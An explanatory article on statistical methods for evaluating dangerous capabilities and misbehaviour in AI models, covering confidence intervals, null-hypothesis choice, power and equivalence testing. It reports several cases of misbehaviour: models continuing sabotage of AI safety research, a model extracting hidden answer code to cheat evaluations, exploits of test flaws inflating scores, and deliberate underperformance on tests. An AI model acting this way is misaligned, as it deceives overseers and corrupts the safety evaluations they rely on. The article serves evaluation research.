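# Statistical tests for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and undesirable behaviour in AI models

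## What these evaluations measure and the statistics they need

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator gives it tasks or puts it in prepared situations, records what it does and scores the outcome. Developers and governments run some evaluations to learn whether a model could cause serious harm, before they decide whether to release it and with what protections. Each of these evaluations covers only a sample of the model's behaviour, often a small one, and a second sample would rarely give exactly the same result. Evaluators use statistics to estimate this variation and to avoid mistaking a lucky run for evidence that a model is safe, or an unlucky run for evidence that it is dangerous.

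### Capability and behaviour

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do a harmful task when directed to. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, directed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step chain, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model finished the chain in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt is a trial, and the evaluation is meant to estimate the success rate, which is the long-run share of trials in which the model does the dangerous task.

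In biology evaluations, each trial is often one person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The improvement in people's performance when they have a model is called the model's uplift.

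Behaviour evaluations measure a model's harm rate, the long-run share of trials in which it shows an undesirable behaviour such as deception, sabotage or cheating. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a test of four Claude models in 297 scenarios, in which each model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI then started the models partway through a sabotage attempt that another AI had written. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of trials, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

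A model can do badly on one count and well on the other. As CSIS points out, a model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous without being disobedient. Evaluators also measure the two differently. For a capability, they try to raise the success rate as high as possible with better prompts, tools and training, which is called elicitation. When they measure behaviour, they try to reproduce the conditions of real use and avoid influencing the rate.

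### What hangs on the result

By 2024 the large developers had published safety frameworks that tie test results to actions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the procedure these frameworks share. The developer works out how a model could do harm, designs proxy tasks for that harm and tries to get the model to do them. If the model can do them, the developer holds back release or further training until it has dealt with the risk. The paper also points out that this procedure assumes a model is safe if evaluators cannot get it to do the tasks.

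In 2026, for example, OpenAI acted before it was sure that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its framework. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, Astra had built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, and OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had by then delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first.

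Frameworks also consider behaviour. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview considered the model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. At that time, only certain customers had access to the model, in a limited research preview.

### The basic ideas, in twenty trials

Suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model's success rate at some attack exceeds a threshold of 10%. An evaluator runs 20 independent trials, and the model succeeds in 4.

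Each trial is like the toss of a weighted coin. We can't observe the model's true success rate, but we can estimate it from the 20 trials as 4/20, or 20%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this approach to language-model testing in general by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate. For pass-or-fail trials it is

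√(estimate × (1 − estimate) / number of trials) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.089,

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 2.5% to 37.5%. The "95%" describes the procedure: if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. (With so few trials the formula is rough. Had the model failed every time, the standard error would come out as zero, as if 20 failures proved the attack impossible.) The threshold of 10% sits inside this interval, and so does a rate more than three times as high.

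A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. The choice of null hypothesis therefore affects the conclusion. For example, the null hypothesis might be that a model's success rate is 10% or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, and the evaluator computes it at the boundary, 10%. A model with that success rate would succeed at least 4 times in 20 independent attempts about 13% of the time. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, so 4 successes would not be significant, but 5 would, with a p-value of 4.3%. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

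That calculation was a one-sided test because it counted only surprisingly high results. A two-sided test counts surprising results in both directions, commonly by doubling the smaller of the two tail probabilities. Five successes in 20 then have a p-value of 8.6% and are no longer significant. Because this choice can determine whether a result is significant, the evaluator has to make it before seeing the data.

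The test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm declares a model above the threshold when it is below. A false clearance declares it below when it is above. Power is the probability that a test reaches its conclusion when that conclusion is true by a stated margin. For a test that sounds the alarm at 5 or more successes in 20, the binomial distribution gives these chances:

| True success rate | 5 or more successes (alarm) | 4 or fewer (no alarm) |
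|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 4% | 96% |
| 20% | 37% | 63% |
| 30% | 76% | 24% |
| 40% | 95% | 5% |

The test rarely raises false alarms, as intended, but it fails to detect a model with twice the permitted success rate 63% of the time. An evaluator who reads "not significant" as "below the threshold" would clear most such models.

This is why a non-significant result is not evidence of absence. It can even be mild evidence of presence. Four successes in 20 are about 2.4 times as probable if the true rate is 20% as they are if it is 10%, so the non-significant result in the example should make the evaluator more worried about a 20% rate. Even zero successes in 20 would not rule out a 10% rate, which produces that result about 12% of the time. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multistage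 biological task. On its own, that finding could mean that the models gave no uplift or that the uplift was too small to detect with 153 people.

### Why ordinary benchmarking is easier

Statistical error is less of a problem for ordinary benchmarks than for dangerous-capability evaluations. In Miller's worked example, a model scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics test, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Miller also observes that a benchmark score usually means little unless it is compared with another model's score. A dangerous-capability score must instead be compared with a threshold, and it is rarely based on as many as 5,000 questions.

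Trials are scarce because they are expensive. A single attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated how long a task models can complete, but had only six tasks of eight hours or more. OpenAI built a new test for Astra from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, includes 22 self-contained challenges. Biological trials need laboratories and volunteers. With samples this small, the large-sample approximations behind most published error bars start to fail.

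The rates that matter may also be close to zero. A failure rate of one in a thousand is negligible on a leaderboard, but over a million uses it means about a thousand harmful acts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model with that rate has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

A false alarm delays a product and adds unnecessary safeguards, while a false clearance may give anyone a capable tool for attacks. Researchers in many sciences plan studies for a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis and 80% power. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, this convention accepts a 20% chance of missing a danger in order to hold false alarms to 5%. For a catastrophic risk, the chance of missing a danger should be the smaller of the two. Kaur derives the standard of proof from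 the harm each error would do. If an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, a developer should release the model only when the odds that it carries the higher risk are 1 to 100 or lower.

### Seeing a success and seeing none

One real success is enough to establish that a capability exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound. After Mythos Preview first took over AISI's simulated network, further trials could only refine the estimate of how often it would do so, and ten attempts leave that estimate imprecise. An exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts extends from about 7% to 65%. A longer unbroken run of successes gives a much narrower range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero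 Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, took over a much better protected network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), so its success rate under those conditions is above roughly 78% with 95% confidence.

Someone has to check how the model got its result before a trial counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, tried to measure the software skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measurement then depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. AISI has found cheating in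 all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even a real success only shows what the model can do under the conditions of the test. The network that Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, and AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems.

A model can fail a task for many reasons other than a lack of capability. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from early cybersecurity testing, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", the second of AISI's simulated networks. AISI warned against reading this as an inability to attack industrial equipment, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part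 of the network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Some of that gain may have come from further training, but a developer who had treated the April failure as the limit of the model's capability would have been wrong within weeks.

A test's failure to find a capability can be evidence that the model lacks it, if the evaluator knows how reliably the test would have exposed a capable model. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go a little too far in concluding that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability at all. Kaur proposes measuring the test's reliability on a positive control, a model that certainly has the capability. Suppose a testing campaign flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to leave an acceptable model unflagged as a dangerous one. If it wrongly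 flags 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports the rate for its positive control. Kaur also concedes that a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms will not behave like the control. More trials do not remove this error.

Evaluations of behaviour usually measure how often a model misbehaves. A run with no harmful outputs can be strong evidence against common misbehaviour, but it does little to rule out rare misbehaviour. Kaur compares two candidate harm rates, one twice the other, on a test of 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run with no harmful outputs is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate. Even a single harmful output favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no harmful outputs favours the lower rate by a factor of only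 1.3, and one harmful output favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. AISI did not conclude from its sabotage results that the models were safe. It had tried a limited number of scenarios, and every model it tested could reliably distinguish them from real use when asked.

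## Stating the claim to be tested

Safety frameworks mostly state their thresholds in words. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model meets the High threshold (the level below Critical) for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with backgrounds such as an undergraduate science degree. Before testing a model against these thresholds, an evaluator has to decide how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant" and how to measure it. Statisticians call the exact quantity an evaluator sets out to estimate the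 estimand.

### From words to a number

Turning "significantly help" into an estimand requires choosing the people, the task, the comparison, the score and the size of improvement that would be too large. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 outside participants up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The estimand was the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

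The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio of 2.53. That is below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.6 if those are standard deviations among nine people per group, or from 0.8 to 7.5 if they are standard errors. Both intervals include 2.8, which supports Anthropic's judgement.

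Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend this ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring. If nobody in the control group can do the task, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. But a ratio is hard to interpret without the control group's score. The control group in this trial averaged 25%, so a ratio of 5 would have required an average of 125%, and no model could have reached Anthropic's upper threshold. If the control group had averaged 1%, a model would have reached the threshold with an average of 5%. Evaluators should therefore report both groups' scores as well as the ratio.

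A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. After readers pointed out that this was unclear, Anthropic clarified the policy in April 2026 to define doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If normal progress is a ninefold gain per year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, whereas a reader might have expected an 18-fold gain.

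The estimand also limits what the evaluator can claim. For example, a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment (Batalis, 2026, *What Did We Actually Measure?*). Anthropic's trial measured written plans, which Anthropic considers a much weaker proxy for real attacks, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

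### These tasks, or all tasks like them

Suppose an evaluator has ten attack tasks and runs a model ten times on each. The model solves three of them every time and the other seven never. Its success rate on these ten tasks is 30%, and further runs would hardly change that figure. But if the evaluator wants to know the model's success rate on all attack tasks of this kind, of which these ten are a sample, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.145. A rough 95% interval then runs from 2% to 58%, even though the model has made 100 attempts.

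Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first estimand benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Their report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks. It shows how mixed models, a kind of regression, can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the example above, a second model might solve the same three tasks and one more, every time. It is certainly better on those ten tasks, but only one task provides evidence that it is better at such tasks in general.

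The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. It is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether a reported interval is right unless the evaluator says which accuracy it estimates.

Benchmark accuracy is enough if the evaluator is concerned only with the tasks tested, such as attacks on one particular network. Most thresholds concern what a model could do in the world, so they require an estimate of generalized accuracy. That estimate depends on the tasks being something like a random sample, which they rarely are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to choose tasks that a machine can easily score. An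 evaluator with ten short, automatically graded challenges can reasonably generalise to other short challenges of that type, but has no statistical basis for an interval that covers cyberattacks in general.

### One attempt or many

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. The 79% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can fail repeatedly without serious consequences and can recognise a success. Otherwise, the 5% figure is. In its cyber evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported success within 30 attempts. It observed that a failed attack on a web application has few consequences for the attacker, so even a moderate success rate could help. In an earlier evaluation using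 open-ended biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not be able to tell which answers were right.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends considering the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, p. If an attempt costs $100 and the success rate is 5%, an attacker pays an average of $2,000 per success.

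A threshold for many attempts implies a threshold for one. If a policy allows at most a 50% chance of success in 30 attempts, it allows a success rate per attempt of at most 1 − 0.5^(1/30), or about 2.3%. The formula can give the wrong answer when the success rate is an average over several tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, for which the formula gives a 79% chance of success within 30 attempts, but its chance of solving a randomly chosen task in that many attempts is only 48%. The formula can also widen the uncertainty. One success in 20 attempts gives an exact 95% interval of 0.1% to 25% for the success rate per attempt, which becomes 4% to almost 100% for the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts.

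### Who has to prove what

Evaluators reject a null hypothesis only if the data strongly contradict it, so the choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. In the earlier example of a policy with a 10% threshold, suppose a model succeeds once in 20 independent trials.

| Null hypothesis | Data that would count against it | p-value for 1 success in 20 | If "not rejected" decides the matter |
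|---|---|---|---|
| The model is safe (rate of 10% or less) | Many successes | 88% | The model is cleared |
| The model is over the threshold (rate of 10% or more) | Few successes | 39% | The model is not cleared |

One success in 20 trials is too little evidence to reject either hypothesis, so the evaluator's verdict is whichever one they started with. Ten successes in 200 trials is also a 5% success rate, but it is enough evidence to reject the second hypothesis, that the rate is 10% or more (p = 0.8%).

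The choice of null hypothesis also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, a small study will usually fail to reject it even when the model is fairly dangerous, and a larger study can only hurt the developer's case. If the null hypothesis is that the model is over the threshold, a small study will usually fail to reject it even when the model is harmless, so the developer needs more trials to show that the model is below the threshold.

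Developers have used the second approach for some important decisions. OpenAI tightened security for Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes similar reasoning from Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible. In the same round of testing, Anthropic had set a 20% threshold for success at a programming task, and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 trials. A model with a true success rate of 20% would do at least that well 21% of the time, so an evaluator who presumed the model safe would have found no statistically significant evidence that it exceeded the threshold. Anthropic instead counted the model as over the threshold and stopped using the task to rule out the capability.

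A test that fails to rule out a capability does not show that the model has it. Anthropic made this distinction explicit for a set of virology tasks. A score below 50% would rule the capability out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would call for more evaluation. For a suite of AI research tasks, it committed in advance to a rule-out threshold of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0.604, so the test did not rule the capability out. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do the full job of an entry-level researcher, partly because none of 18 heavy users on its staff believed that it could. An outsider would find this survey of the developer's own employees much harder to check than the test score.

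### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Many safety claims compare a new model with an older one whose risks the developer has already assessed. Let D be the new model's true success rate minus the old model's, d the observed difference and SE its standard error. The margin m is the smallest difference that would matter. Each of the three standard tests allows a 5% error rate:

| Test | Claim | Null hypothesis | Claim established if |
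|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The new model is more capable | D ≤ 0 | d − 1.645 SE > 0 |
| Non-inferiority | The new model is not more dangerous by m or more | D ≥ m | d + 1.645 SE < m |
| Equivalence | The models differ by less than m in either direction | D ≤ −m or D ≥ m | d − 1.645 SE > −m and d + 1.645 SE < m |

The term "non-inferiority" comes from medicine, where researchers test whether a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, "worse" means more dangerous. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Claude Mythos 5. To test such a claim statistically, an evaluator would need to set a margin, which is the largest increase in danger that still counts as "not much worse". Without a margin, if the two models are equally dangerous, no number of trials can reliably rule out that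 the new one is slightly more dangerous.

The equivalence test is known as TOST, for "two one-sided tests". Suppose a developer has evaluated a model and then compresses it to make it cheaper to run. The evaluator wants to know whether the earlier results still apply, and decides that a difference of 5 percentage points would matter. In 400 independent trials each, the original succeeds 120 times (30%) and the compressed version 128 times (32%). The standard error of the difference is

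√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 400) ≈ 0.033.

In the first test, the null hypothesis is that the compressed version is worse at the task by 5 points or more. The test statistic is (0.02 + 0.05) / 0.033 ≈ 2.1, with a p-value of 1.6%. In the second, the null hypothesis is that the compressed version is better by 5 points or more. The test statistic is (0.02 − 0.05) / 0.033 ≈ −0.9, with a p-value of 18%. Establishing equivalence requires rejecting both hypotheses, and the evaluator cannot reject the second. An ordinary test shows no significant difference between the versions (p = 54%), which a careless evaluator could present as proof that they are the same. With 2,000 trials of each version and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to 0.0146 and the larger p-value to 2%, which would establish equivalence.

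The evaluator can get the same answers from a 90% confidence interval, which must lie between −5 and +5 points to show equivalence. With 400 trials the interval runs from −3.4 to 7.4, which is too wide, and with 2,000 it runs from −0.4 to 4.4, which is within the limits. If only an increase in danger matters, the evaluator can drop the −5 limit and test for non-inferiority.

A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalence. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models' safety scores under different scaffolds, using an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, which it treats as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. One scaffold had a significant effect (p = 0.017) that was still reliably smaller than 2 points. In separate comparisons for each benchmark, only 4 of 12 met the standard for equivalence.

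The result of these tests depends heavily on the margin, and almost any claim can pass if the margin is chosen to suit it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a 5-point margin to compare eight top-scoring models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. This is reasonable for choosing between products, but for a dangerous capability the margin should be based on how much extra harm the policy allows. If the old model succeeds 1% of the time, a 5-point margin allows the new model to succeed nearly six times as often.

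*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that the data support. In the compression example, that margin is 7.4 points with 400 trials and 4.4 with 2,000. The evaluator then does not have to choose a margin, and readers can compare the reported one with their own limit. A policy still has to set that limit before anyone sees the result.

### Planning for the costlier error

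Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of harmful uplift should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend keeping the significance level at 5% and choosing a sample large enough for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. If a study finds no significant uplift, they want an equivalence test before anyone claims that the model is safe. They also favour lenient corrections for testing several hypotheses, which preserve power but allow more false alarms.

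The cost in participants is easy to estimate. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

(1.645 + z)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.645 for 95%. If 5% of people succeed without the model, the formula gives:

| Uplift to detect | Success rate with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
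|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25% | 37 | 64 |
| 2.8 times | 14% | 129 | 225 |

Raising power from 80% to 95% takes about 75% more people. Among the earlier studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the largest that compared separate groups and reported its sample size had 25 people per group. An evaluator who can't recruit more people could get the extra power by raising the significance level instead. With 37 people per group, detecting a fivefold uplift with 95% power requires a significance level of about 20%, so about one in five studies of a model that gives no uplift would produce a false alarm.

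The choice of effect size matters even more than the power. A study with 64 people per group, planned for a fivefold uplift, would miss a 2.8-fold uplift about 45% of the time, and 2.8 was the highest ratio that Anthropic considered acceptable in its 2025 trial. With the proposed 95% power and 5% significance level, the chance of missing an uplift of the chosen size equals the chance of a false alarm when there is no uplift, so the proposal gives the two errors equal priority rather than putting missed uplifts first.

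### What to fix in advance

Almost all the choices described so far can change the verdict, so the evaluator should make them before seeing the data. This is called prespecification. The plan behind *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), for instance, included the commitment "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

A plan should fix the estimand, the null hypothesis, any margin, the significance level, the number of trials and the stopping rule. It should also fix what counts as a success and which trials to exclude. When METR measured how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, the first estimate was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that reviewers then found some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who writes the rule for such cases after seeing both figures can choose between them. The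 plan also needs rules for refusals and broken tasks. In tests of behaviour, the definition of failure may need to cover two kinds of error. Anthropic, in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, asks researchers to count needless refusals as well as harmful responses.

Elicitation is harder to fix in advance, because evaluators find the best prompts and tools by trial and error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Evaluators can also develop the set-up on practice tasks, then freeze it and run the real trials on new tasks. A set-up frozen too early may not suit later models. On one suite of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for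 the older model.

Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can still plan each study before running it. Publishing a plan may reveal dangerous details, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep confidential registries and have independent experts review the methods before data collection starts.

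For the 10% threshold, a plan might specify 200 independent attempts at one simulated network, with the model's safeguards off and a fixed token budget. The estimand would be the success rate per attempt on that network. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, 12 or fewer successes would rule out a rate of 10% or more, and 28 or more would rule out a rate of 10% or less. The plan would also have to specify what happens after 13 to 27 successes. It might require the developer to apply the stronger safeguards until a second, separately planned set of trials rules out a rate of 10% or more.

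## Intervals and tests for one score from a small set of tasks

Suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model's success rate on some kind of attack is 50% or more. An evaluator runs the model once on each of 20 tasks, and it succeeds at 7. The estimate, 35%, is well below the threshold, but 20 tasks may be too few to rule out a true rate of 50%. The methods below treat the tasks as independent draws from all tasks of that kind. If some of the tasks resemble one another, they provide less information than 20 independent tasks would.

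### The normal approximation

The simplest interval is the one used in the earlier 20-trial example. If X is the number of successes in n trials and p̂ = X/n, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.107,

or 14.1% to 55.9%. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution.

The approximation is poor with few trials or a rate near 0 or 1. The bell curve is symmetric and unbounded, so one success in 20 gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. The formula also estimates the standard error from the same data as the rate, so when a model by chance succeeds less often than usual, the estimated rate is too low and, for rates below 50%, the interval is too narrow. If the model fails or passes every task, the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison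 and Ivanova, 2025) reports both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, where some models' intervals went past 100% or had no width.

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated evaluations in which it would contain the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the normal interval and found that it varies erratically. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, and 91.1% if the true rate is 10.7%. Adding trials can also reduce coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, it rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592.

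Coverage drops at 592 trials because one success in 591 trials gives an interval that just reaches 0.5%, while one success in 592 gives an interval that falls just short. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 15% chance of producing exactly one success, and in all of those cases the interval now misses the true rate. Nearly all the intervals that miss at 592 trials lie entirely below the true rate, which is the dangerous direction for a safety evaluation.

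Many textbooks allow the normal interval if there are at least 5 successes and 5 failures. The example meets this rule, with 7 successes and 13 failures. Brown and colleagues show that such rules do not work. When at least 5 successes and 5 failures are expected, coverage can fall to 87.5%, even in very large samples. Requiring 10 of each raises this minimum only to 92.6%.

### Three better intervals

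The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, also uses the normal distribution, but it does not estimate the standard error from the data. For each candidate rate p, it uses the standard error that p itself would imply, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4),

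where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the example this is 0.374 ± 0.193, or 18.1% to 56.7%. The centre has moved from 35% towards 50%, and the limits can never go below 0 or above 1.

Anyone checking a published score by hand can add two successes and two failures to the data and then use the normal formula. This gives the Agresti–Coull interval. For nine successes in 24 trials, it runs from 21.2% to 57.4%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval for samples of more than 40 because it is simple.

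The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, with no approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which 7 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 7 or fewer would. Software finds both limits from the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

- lower limit: the 2.5% point of Beta(X, n − X + 1)
- upper limit: the 97.5% point of Beta(X + 1, n − X)

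For 7 successes in 20, the interval runs from 15.4% to 59.2%.

The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the updated distribution is Beta(X + 1, n − X + 1). Here that is Beta(8, 14), whose middle 95% runs from 18.1% to 57.0%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds one half to each count instead of one and gives 17.2% to 56.8%.

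If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside a 95% Bayesian interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The evaluator can also calculate the probability that the rate is above the 50% threshold, which is 9.5% under the uniform prior. But this probability depends on the prior. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 10%, the same 7 successes would give a probability of only 0.4%. Developers who expect their models to be safe should not be able to build that expectation into the result, so a flat or nearly flat prior is the better default for safety claims.

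All four intervals in the table contain the 50% threshold, so none rules it out. The other columns give each method's exact coverage with 20 trials at four possible true rates.

| 95% interval | 7 successes in 20 | Coverage at a true rate of 5% | At 10% | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14.1% to 55.9% | 64% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Wilson | 18.1% to 56.7% | 92% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
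| Beta, uniform prior | 18.1% to 57.0% | 92% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 15.4% to 59.2% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

For true rates near 50%, the choice of method hardly matters, even with 20 trials. When the true rate is 5%, the normal interval misses it more than a third of the time, almost always because the model failed all 20 tasks and the interval contains only zero.

### Do evaluations of language models need these methods?

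Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of pass-or-fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this process five times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, for nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.

The normal interval contained the true rate too rarely at every sample size. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so about 1 in 13 missed it instead of 1 in 20. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly on small samples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage throughout, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend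 Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations.

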